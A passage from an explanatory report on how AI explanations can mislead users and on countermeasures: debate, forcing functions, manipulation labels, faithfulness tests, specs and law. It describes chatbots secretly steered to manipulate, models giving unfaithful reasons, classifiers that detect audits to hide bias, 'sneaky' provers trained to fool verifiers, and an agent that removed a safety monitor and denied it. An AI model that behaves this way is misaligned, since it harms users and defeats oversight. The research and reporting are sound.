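Reading both sides raised people's accuracy by 21 points when the ordinary explanation was wrong but lowered it by 14 points when that explanation was right. On those figures, two-sided explanations would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than 40% of the time. The same calculation for Palod and colleagues' results gives about 36%. Most people wouldn't use an assistant that was wrong that often, so two-sided explanations would usually make them somewhat less accurate. They may still be worth using for a five-year loan, where accepting bad advice does much more harm than hesitating over good advice.

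Wikipedia passages did about as well as the two-sided explanations, which fits later evidence that sources help people more than explanations do. But readers spent two and a half minutes per claim with the passages, compared with one minute with a one-sided explanation.

The workers' comments suggest that two-sided explanations worked partly because ChatGPT was bad at defending falsehoods. About 42% of the reasons workers gave were that one side was more convincing, and 27% were that both sides ended up supporting the same answer. A better model would give readers fewer of these clues.

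Arguments against a correct answer can be weak in a different way, by listing possible mistakes without evidence that the AI made any of them. In one of Palod and colleagues' examples, the AI solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer only listed possible errors, such as forgetting to halve the result. A confident reader might dismiss this, but a less confident one might reject a good answer because of it.

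A dishonest operator can also write the arguments on both sides. The loan site could give "the application takes ten minutes" as its reason against Loan B and still leave out the extra $1,470. The navigation agent used a similar trick when it compared its route only with worse ones.

### A debate with a human judge

In a debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question over several rounds, and a person or a weaker model decides which one is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this procedure in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. In a debate about the two loans, the model arguing for Loan A would have an incentive to mention the total cost.

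Early results on debate were mixed, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges in the same situation, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

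Carro and colleagues studied debate without a hidden text for the debaters to quote, which is closer to how most people use a chatbot. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology, and chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thought supersonic airliners had never existed might also believe that American policy in the 1970s supported only exploratory research on them. Each person picked the statement that seemed true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

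Among people who read debates, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). In a comparison group, people could question a single AI adviser, which argued for either the true or the false statement, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate helped, but its readers started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve, and they ended only modestly above the 50% they would have got by guessing.

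The paper also reports that the benefit transferred to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but the rise in accuracy, from 50.6% to 58.4%, wasn't close to statistically significant (p = 1.0). Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but a borrower usually decides alone.

AI judges were unreliable in these experiments, so asking another AI to judge the debate for her might not help. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. That drop wasn't quite statistically significant.

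Debate protects people only if both sides argue seriously. Carro and colleagues told each debater to defend its statement consistently, but a loan site that ran both debaters could tell the one arguing for Loan A to lose. The borrower would be safer asking an assistant unconnected to the site to make the case against Loan B. She would also have to read up to 600 words per question if the debates were as long as those in the study, so debate suits large decisions better than everyday ones.

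### Thinking before seeing the advice

Another approach is to change when people see the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt the habit of accepting an AI's answer straight away. For example, an interface can ask people to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, or delay the AI's advice. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), these functions reduced uncritical acceptance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did.

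*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. A company that tests its interface for customer satisfaction would probably remove these designs, even if it didn't want to mislead anyone.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs all failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. The designs did especially badly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help. In another experiment, showing people only part of the AI's solution made them accept fewer wrong answers than showing no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better still. Palod and colleagues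 also cite Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in which several interventions reduced overreliance on a language model without improving appropriate reliance. Someone who becomes more suspicious of everything will catch more errors but will also reject more good advice.

Thinking before reading an AI's explanation probably helps most when a person can form a reasonable view alone. In the skin-image experiments, doctors deferred less to the AI if they made their own diagnosis before reading its explanation. A borrower can first multiply each loan's monthly payment by the number of months. If she has already written down that Loan B costs about $1,470 more, it will be harder for the assistant to present it as the cheap option. A layperson looking at an unfamiliar mole has no similar calculation to do.

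Unlike most safeguards, this one doesn't depend on the operator, since anyone can work out an answer before opening a chatbot. But that answer may not survive a long conversation with an assistant that keeps arguing. *AI Watchdog*, which concerns this kind of manipulation, reports no known test of forcing functions against it.

### Tools for checking an answer

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a built-in check would make people more sceptical of false health information. Their 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it a prompt, received false information and rated how credible it was. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

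*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which participants used either a more or a less conversational assistant. They also saw one of four designs: no check, a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a button they could click to check it, or a button they had to click before going on. Nearly half of the participants used the check when it was optional. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, so the warning icon alone was not enough. The more conversational assistant made people trust the false information more.

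People who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, which could explain some of the difference between them and the others. The compulsory button reduces this problem, because sceptical and trusting people alike had to press it. But the assistant's information was always false, so the experiment can't show whether a check also restores trust in correct information or simply makes people doubt whatever they check. It also measured how credible people found the information, not what they would do about their health.

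*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) studied 199 people who could check a chatbot's answers in any way they liked. Each person was given six factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot, based on GPT-4.1, gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones, with links, and a browser extension recorded which pages people opened.

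Checking was mostly a matter of habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page for every question, and 63 never opened any. People who generally trusted chatbots more checked less. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to how much people checked. They rarely used the chatbot's own links, which were the most convenient way to check but made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages they opened.

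Opening more web pages had no detectable link with accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. Consulting another AI tool was linked to higher accuracy overall, but the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot was right, so the second AI seems to have helped people more in confirming correct answers than in catching wrong ones.

This was a hard test for web searches because Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which sources conflict and used the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer. But people who have just installed software that records their browsing probably check more than usual, so the share who never check may be higher in ordinary life.

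A check that the operator provides may offer little protection. The loan site could add a "verify" button that correctly confirms that Loan B costs $101 less each month but leaves out the total cost. People in the bail experiment could ask about what the explanation had left out, but that software answered accurately, and a manipulative operator's might not. To catch a selective explanation, the borrower needs an independent tool that calculates the loan's total cost whether or not the site mentions it.

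### Labels on manipulative wording

Labels can mark manipulative sentences as the user reads them. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface with such labels and tested it on 488 people in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. Each participant asked a chatbot for advice on one of eight topics. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful conclusion, such as taking high risks with their savings.

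After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, any reply that used a manipulative tactic had a tag under it classifying the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking the tag highlighted the phrase and showed the name of the tactic, how it might affect the reader, and the hidden aim it could serve. A summary showed how often the chatbot had used such tactics. The other 250 participants talked to the same chatbot without these features.

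People rated a statement about their topic from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's harmful conclusion without labels and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. People who saw the labels also thought the advice was more biased and the chatbot had worse intentions. The 78% reduction is the largest effect of any safeguard in this section, and the sample is much larger than Palod and colleagues'.

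But the labels had an advantage they wouldn't have in ordinary use. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a private plan that recorded which tactic it would use and why, and the interface took its labels from that plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a standard scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A language model's labels hardly agreed with theirs at all, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11.

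So the interface works if the manipulator's software discloses its plans to manipulate, but an operator who wanted to mislead customers would not pass those plans to a labelling tool. An honest company could use the method to monitor its own assistant, although blocking the reply would make more sense than showing it with a warning. Smith and colleagues suggest using the plans to interrupt manipulation before it reaches the user.

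It is also unclear which part of the interface produced the effect. People in the labelled group learned that the chatbot might be manipulative, which phrases to distrust and what it was trying to get them to believe. Any one of these might account for most of the effect, and the researchers didn't test them separately. In the index-fund experiment, disclosing that a bank had a stake in people's choices did not make the chatbot less influential. Specific labels may work better than a general disclosure, but the two experiments are too different to show this.

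Nobody in the experiment talked to an honest chatbot, so the results don't show how false alarms would affect people. A real labelling tool would make mistakes. If it flagged the honest explanation of Loan B, with its monthly limit and total cost, the borrower might reject a loan that suits her. If it missed a misleading explanation, she might take the absence of a tag as approval. Omissions are also harder to find in a sentence than the tactics on the researchers' list, such as flattery, false urgency and appeals to authority. For example, "Loan B costs $101 less each month" contains no flattery or false urgency, but it leaves out the total cost.

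Even with labels in front of them, people showed no resistance in about 40% of their messages and confronted the chatbot about its motives in fewer than 5%. They were about six times as likely to dispute what it said as to question why it was saying it. People who resisted less tended to change their beliefs more, but this doesn't show that arguing back protected people, because those who were already harder to persuade may have argued more.

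### Warnings and training

A general warning is the easiest safeguard to add, and many chatbots already display one. Liao and Sundar's icon, a warning of this kind, didn't reduce trust by itself. Smith and colleagues cite research showing that people stop noticing repeated warnings. They also cite evidence that disclosing an adviser's bias can backfire, because some people then feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust. A borrower who reads that the site earns a commission may feel that turning down Loan B would mean accusing the site of dishonesty.

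Preparing people in advance has a better record, at least outside AI. Psychologists use the term "inoculation" for teaching people about a misleading argument, often with a weakened example, before they encounter it. Smith and colleagues cite a review by John Banas and Stephen Rains (2010), which combined many experiments on inoculation and advance warnings and found average effects of about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. With an effect of 0.4, the average prepared person would resist persuasion better than about 65% of unprepared people. This benefit is modest, and most of the experiments tested fixed messages, not a chatbot that can change its argument when the first one fails.

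Some of Si and colleagues' participants already used the kind of logical check that Danry and colleagues want to teach. When people reached the right verdict despite a wrong explanation, the most common reason they gave, in about 41% of cases, was that the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT rejected the claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, but its explanation gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in the Bronx, New York.

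Readers can learn to look for contradictions like this, but doing so may become less useful as models improve. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training a model to win people's approval made its arguments for wrong answers more consistent. Checking an explanation's logic also does not help when the explanation is valid and true but incomplete.

Training people to distrust AI in general would be a mistake. In Yazan and colleagues' study, people with less trust in chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong and worse when it was right. People who said they knew more about how chatbots work also did better when it was wrong, but did not do detectably worse when it was right. If that knowledge caused the difference, teaching it would help people reject wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. The study can't show whether it did, because it only measured people's familiarity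 with a list of terms and didn't test the effect of teaching them.

Relying on AI to do the teaching looks less promising. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with AI built no lasting skill in telling true claims from false ones, so correcting someone's belief about one headline evidently doesn't prepare them to judge others.

A simple habit specific to loans would probably help the borrower more than a course in logic. She could ask for the total cost of every offer before reading any recommendation, much as customers in the flight experiments got better advice by asking for a neutral table and the cheapest acceptable option. If the site gives her the correct terms, this habit would expose both the selective explanation of Loan B and the false one. It wouldn't reveal a hidden instruction behind an accurate and complete explanation.

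## Testing and constraining explanations before users see them

A tester can change the facts of a case and check whether the recommendation changes as the explanation implies it would. The borrower can't find a hidden instruction just by reading more carefully.

### Changing one factor at a time

If the assistant really recommends Loan B because of the borrower's $250 limit, raising the limit to $400 should often change its answer. Changing a detail the assistant doesn't cite, such as the borrower's job, should make little difference. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester has to ask each version of the question many times and compare how often the assistant recommends Loan B.

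In a hypothetical test, the assistant recommends Loan B in 90 of 100 attempts. The tester then changes one thing at a time and asks another 100 times after each change.

| What the tester changed | Recommended Loan B | Effect on the answers | Explanations that cite this factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit, from $250 to $400 | 86% | 0.008 | 95% |
| The borrower's job | 88% | 0.002 | 10% |
| A hidden instruction to favour the lender, now removed | 30% | 1.03 | 0% |

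The effects in the table use a measure from Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*. If p is the share of answers that favoured Loan B before the change and q is the share afterwards, the effect is:

effect = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

For the hidden instruction, this is 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.1), or about 1.03. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the last two columns. It is close to 1 when explanations mostly cite the factors that matter and falls below 0 when they mostly cite the ones that don't. Here it is −0.58, but it would be 0.99 if the limit had the large effect and the instruction the small one.

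The paper's opening example shows the same pattern in a real model. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

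The full method uses a second language model to list the factors in a question and rewrite the question with one factor changed or removed. Matton and colleagues applied it to 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, and collected 50 answers to each version. The ranges in the table are 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Faithfulness on social bias questions | Faithfulness on medical questions |
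|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The ranges overlap so much that the ranking of the models is uncertain. The individual cases are more informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man were helping with a bake sale. One checked the oven, the other asked for help with measurements, and the models were asked who was incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that they couldn't tell, and the two GPT models gave the question's ambiguity as their reason. But when the researchers removed the mention of wealth, which left the question just as ambiguous, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered caution that the models learned in safety training, and their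 explanations left this out.

GPT-3.5 still scored 0.72 on that question because its explanations cited the men's tasks, which had an even larger effect on its answers. So a good score can hide the omission a reader would most want to know about. In a medical case about a young woman with signs of an eating disorder, Claude's explanations always cited her vital signs and never her mental state on arrival, although her mental state affected its answers more than four times as much.

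These models are now old, and 60 questions is a small sample. The model that rewrote the questions sometimes made mistakes, and the method can fail when two factors are closely related. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the more basic objection that existing faithfulness tests don't suit language models, whose answers vary from run to run and can change with small differences in wording. Asking 50 times accounts for the variation between runs. To account for wording, a tester could also rephrase the question without changing any facts and measure how much the answers change.

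### Checking what an explanation predicts

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* scores explanations by how much they help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. A tester can do this without listing every factor. The borrower needs to make similar predictions if she plans to use the assistant again.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model rewrites an input so that its own answer should change, and the researchers feed the new version back to see if it does. They also check how small the change is and whether it involves the evidence that people consider relevant. Suppose the borrower reads that the assistant would have recommended Loan A if her limit were $320, just above that loan's payment of $313. She can test this by entering $320. A limit of $10,000 might also change the answer, but it would tell her little about the real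 threshold.

Outsiders can run all these tests on any model they can query, since the tests require only its answers and explanations. But they can't remove an instruction they don't know about. A tester using the loan site could change the limit and the job, notice that neither matters much, and suspect another cause, but only someone with access to the site's instructions could confirm it.

An operator can also try to recognise when its model is being tested. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020) built a classifier that applied a biased rule to realistic cases and a harmless one to the artificial-looking cases that these two explanation tools generate. The tools then reported harmless reasons for a model that discriminated against real people. Tests that use realistic questions should be harder to recognise.

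Faithfulness tests also miss explanations that deceive by leaving out facts the AI didn't use. If the total cost of Loan B had no influence on the recommendation, an explanation that omits it is faithful but still misleads the borrower.

### Fixing the method and opening the model

Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing the explanation method in advance, which leaves a provider less room to mislead. This limits manipulation more effectively if someone other than the provider chooses the method, because a lender could commit to one whose explanations rarely mention gender.

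For a language model, the equivalent is to fix what every explanation must contain. The loan site could show the monthly payment, the total cost and its own commission for each offer, in the same order every time, before the assistant adds anything. That would prevent the selective explanation of Loan B without a test of faithfulness, but it wouldn't show which of those facts determined the recommendation.

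Independent reviewers could test explanations, depending on how much access they have. Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that reviewers who can only send questions to a model miss problems they could find with access to its internals or to records of how the developer built it. For explanations, the most useful access may be less technical. A reviewer who can read the operator's instructions and run the assistant with and without them could expose a sponsored recommendation in an afternoon. But she has to be sure the company has given her the same system its customers use.

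### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid separate explanations where the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation simpler than the model must sometimes be wrong about it, because if it always matched the model, nobody would need the original. A reader who knows that an explanation is right 90% of the time still can't tell whether it is right about her case.

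Rudin also reports that, for tables of meaningful facts such as income and debt, careful work usually produces a simple model about as accurate as a complex one, contrary to the common assumption that simple models are less accurate. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that predicts new arrests from age, sex and previous offences about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use. She proposes not using a complex model for a high-stakes decision if an equally accurate simple one exists.

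The fairwashing experiments strengthen her argument. If a company insists that a short list of fair-looking rules describes its model well, a regulator could ask why the company doesn't make its decisions with those rules instead.

One reply is that accuracy matters more than understanding. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. This argument is persuasive for a diagnostic tool that doctors and patients both want to be accurate, but less so for a lender's model, which could predict defaults accurately and still treat women unfairly.

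Readable models also don't make readers careful. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked predicted its output better but were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Rudin's proposal therefore helps an auditor or a journalist more than a hurried customer.

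Some tasks have no adequate simple model. Atakishiyev and colleagues associate directly readable models with techniques such as linear regression and small decision trees, and models of that kind can't hold a conversation. But a loan site doesn't need a language model to choose the loan. It could apply a public rule that recommends the offer with the lowest total cost among those within the customer's monthly limit. With a monthly limit of $250, the rule picks Loan B, and with a limit of $400, it picks Loan A. A chatbot could answer questions about the result without affecting it.

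### Training models to write checkable solutions

Where a language model does have to work out the answer, a developer can train it to show work that others can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, developed a way to do this at OpenAI, using grade-school maths problems. It adapts an earlier idea by Anil and colleagues and has three steps, which the researchers repeat:

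1. They train a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a written solution is correct.
2. They train a larger model, the prover, in two roles. As a "helpful" prover it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and as a "sneaky" prover it earns one for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. They retrain the verifier on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones.

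The helpful prover became more accurate during training, and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although no humans took part in the training.

The verifier here keeps learning from the deceptive solutions, whereas the model that Wen and colleagues studied learned to satisfy a fixed reward, and its errors became harder for people to spot. But people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the procedure also produces a model that is better at misleading people, and the developer has to keep that model out of use.

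Training for checkability also reduced accuracy, a loss that later researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by using two models. One solves the problem and stays unchanged, which preserves the system's accuracy. The other, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. The paper describes the improvement in legibility as qualitative and names studies with human readers as a next step.

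A translation can be faithful to the written solution even if that solution misreports how the solver reached its answer, which matters more for advice than for mathematics. The method also needs problems with known answers to train the verifier, and there is no known answer to whether a particular borrower should prefer a lower payment to a lower total. Unlike most work on persuasion, this research is about explanations themselves, but a user can see only whether an assistant's solutions are easy to check, not whether the company trained it this way.

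### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the five organising values of the 29 October 2026 edition. One is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The model should also approach questions objectively by default, and shouldn't adopt a view just because it expects the user to like it.

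*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a detailed Japanese comparison of the revised Model Spec with the August edition, describes two other rules that bear directly on explanations. First, when there are several reasonable ways to do a task and the user would probably want to compare them, the model should briefly describe the important trade-offs. On a natural reading, that would include the higher total cost of Loan B. Second, when the model draws on memories or files, it should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. This is a sensible response to the finding that models are less likely to acknowledge preferences they pick up from someone's emails or notes.

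How much these rules protect the borrower depends on who can override them. OpenAI ranks its rules by authority, and the operator of a loan site counts as a developer, with more authority than the site's customers. Developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, so the site can override the default of objectivity by telling the model to argue for Loan B.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) backs the defaults with a firmer commitment not to allow the company's models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that these "red lines" are unchanged. It isn't obvious whether a commission-driven argument for an ordinary loan would cross one. OpenAI also promised in 2025 that users of its own products, such as ChatGPT, would be able to learn the important rules and reasons behind a model's behaviour. It encourages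 outside developers to do the same but doesn't require it.

Mowshowitz finds that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The loan is a difficult case because Loan B does fit the borrower's budget.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining values than on ranking rules. Its honesty standards are unusually relevant to AI explanations. It says Claude should avoid creating false impressions, even through technically true statements or selective emphasis, and should influence people only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a warning sign of manipulation. Claude's reasoning before an answer should also reflect the real reasons for its behaviour. Operators may restrict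 what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests.

If followed, this would rule out both the selective and the unfaithful explanation of Loan B. But in Costello and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released after the constitution, still argued for conspiracy theories when instructed to.

OpenAI has repeatedly acknowledged a similar gap, saying that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that a week before the October edition appeared, OpenAI disclosed that one of the company's agents had taken out a safety monitor and later denied it. The rule on honesty forbids this kind of false account of the model's own conduct.

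### Whether outsiders can check compliance

Because the rules are public, outsiders can compare them with what the models do. *SpecEval* (2025) automated the comparison for 16 models from six developers. The researchers took more than 100 rules from the developers' documents, generated prompts to test each one, and used the developers' own models to judge the replies. Even by that lenient standard, they found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The real gap could be larger for rules against misleading users, because a model that doesn't recognise selective emphasis as misleading will miss it in its own replies.

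Outsiders have less evidence about *why* a model gave a reason. OpenAI hides some models' reasoning traces from users and developers, except perhaps in summary, partly for competitive reasons. Some evaluators have more access than the public. 日本時事新聞 reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, an independent evaluator, internal access like that of its employees to analyse the company's risks. Nothing comparable exists for the many businesses that build assistants on top of these models.

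### Tests for harmful manipulation

Google added "harmful manipulation" to the risks in its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Its researchers then published their method for testing this risk in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

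Each participant rated a belief from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic by either talking to the model for at least five exchanges or turning over information cards, and then rated the belief again. The model always had a secret goal. In one version, the researchers told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up, as a loan site might ask its assistant to favour a lender but keep to the facts. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, including by committing money.

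The researchers separately measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and how much people changed their beliefs and behaviour. The model used such tactics when told to, and it changed both beliefs and behaviour. Results differed between topics and countries, so a reassuring result about health advice in Britain is weak evidence that financial advice in India is safe. Using manipulative tactics more often didn't consistently make the model more successful. A company therefore can't estimate the harm by counting suspicious phrases before release, even though that would be much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people.

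This test measures persuasion in conversation and can't isolate the effect of manipulation. Participants may have changed their minds because of good arguments, which is why the researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy". No group talked to a model without a secret goal. The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison shows how much more persuasive the model was than one-sided written information.

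To test explanations, researchers would have to keep the recommendation the same, vary only the reasons, and count how many people choose the worse loan. Google has released its materials, so an outside group with enough money could adapt them.

Testing whether a model will try to persuade someone is cheaper because it doesn't require human participants. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) asked models from the leading companies to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. The latest GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. The tests needed no special access or tricks.

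Claude's behaviour in the conspiracy experiments suggests that refusals on extreme topics don't extend to every false claim.

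## What the law requires of explanations and forbids as manipulation

If a lender refuses a borrower, she can demand reasons in both the EU and the United States. The borrower choosing between Loan A and Loan B usually can't, because the site has only advised her and nobody has made a decision about her. If the advice is misleading, she has to rely on bans on manipulation and deception. The ban in the EU's AI Act applies only to significant harm, but older consumer law covers much of the gap.

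### The right to an explanation in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights over decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect them, such as refusing an online credit application. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the EU's Court of Justice explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

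A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate in 2019, but the agency added nothing to it, and the enforcement authority decided that the agency had already done enough.

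CK appealed to a court in Vienna, which asked an expert what information she would need. The expert said CK would need the data about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. She would also need a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account.

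The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It ruled that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The agency must tell her which of her personal data it used, however complex the calculation.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. An explanation that sounds reasonable but describes a different procedure does not meet it, whether or not the company meant to mislead.

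Whether a true but selective explanation would comply is less clear. The lender whose rule is income minus debt might tell a refused applicant only that she needed 10,000 less debt. The CJEU said a national court could accept information about how much a change in the personal data would have changed the result, which is roughly what this lender provides. But the applicant doesn't learn that the lender also used her income, so the explanation probably falls short. Leaving out gender would be a clearer breach if the model used it. However, a lender whose model uses hundreds of inputs has to choose which to mention to keep the explanation concise, and the ruling gives little guidance on how to choose.

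The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the decision rested on the reasons she received. It argued that any company could otherwise supply incorrect information. The Court of Justice did not explicitly establish such a right, but it ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An official can therefore compare the explanation with the model even when CK can't.

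Companies can't easily avoid these duties by splitting the work between a scoring agency and a lender. Under an earlier ruling, *SCHUFA*, a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*). Proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026).

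### The AI Act's duties and their dates

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* is broader than the GDPR in one respect, because it also covers decisions a person makes based on an AI system's output. It applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation using the system (the deployer) to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". An assistant that only compares two loans probably falls outside the high-risk list.

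Article 13 requires a company that supplies a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. A bank that buys a scoring model should then be able to explain the results to its customers.

The European Union changed the timetable in July 2026 through an amendment often called the AI Omnibus.

| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
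| Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026, with some exceptions |
| Article 86 | Explaining individual decisions | 2 August 2026, at least on paper |
| Article 13, for uses such as credit scoring | Information for deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for AI in certain regulated products | Information for deployers | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment does not postpone Article 86, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that duties the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their original dates. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendment postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The Act will cover most high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the new date. On the most natural reading, an applicant refused a loan can't yet use Article 86 against a lender's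 existing model, and may have to wait years if the lender doesn't significantly change the model's design.

Once it applies, a selective explanation would fail if it left out a main element of the decision, such as a gender rule that determined the result. It could still leave out minor factors, and the lender would be the first to judge which factors are minor. Article 13 is stricter because it requires the supplier's instructions to be complete as well as correct, but those instructions go to the lender, not the applicant.

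### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders must "disclose the actual reasons for denial", even if the applicant may not see how a factor relates to her creditworthiness. CDIA, the credit-reporting industry's trade association, quotes this passage in its account of the rules on AI. The commentary also forbids lenders to omit any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal.

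A lender still has some choice over which reasons count as principal. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to rank the factors in a credit score. One compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other compares her with all applicants. In this invented example, a higher score is better:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
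|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Debt | 20 | 45 | 40 |

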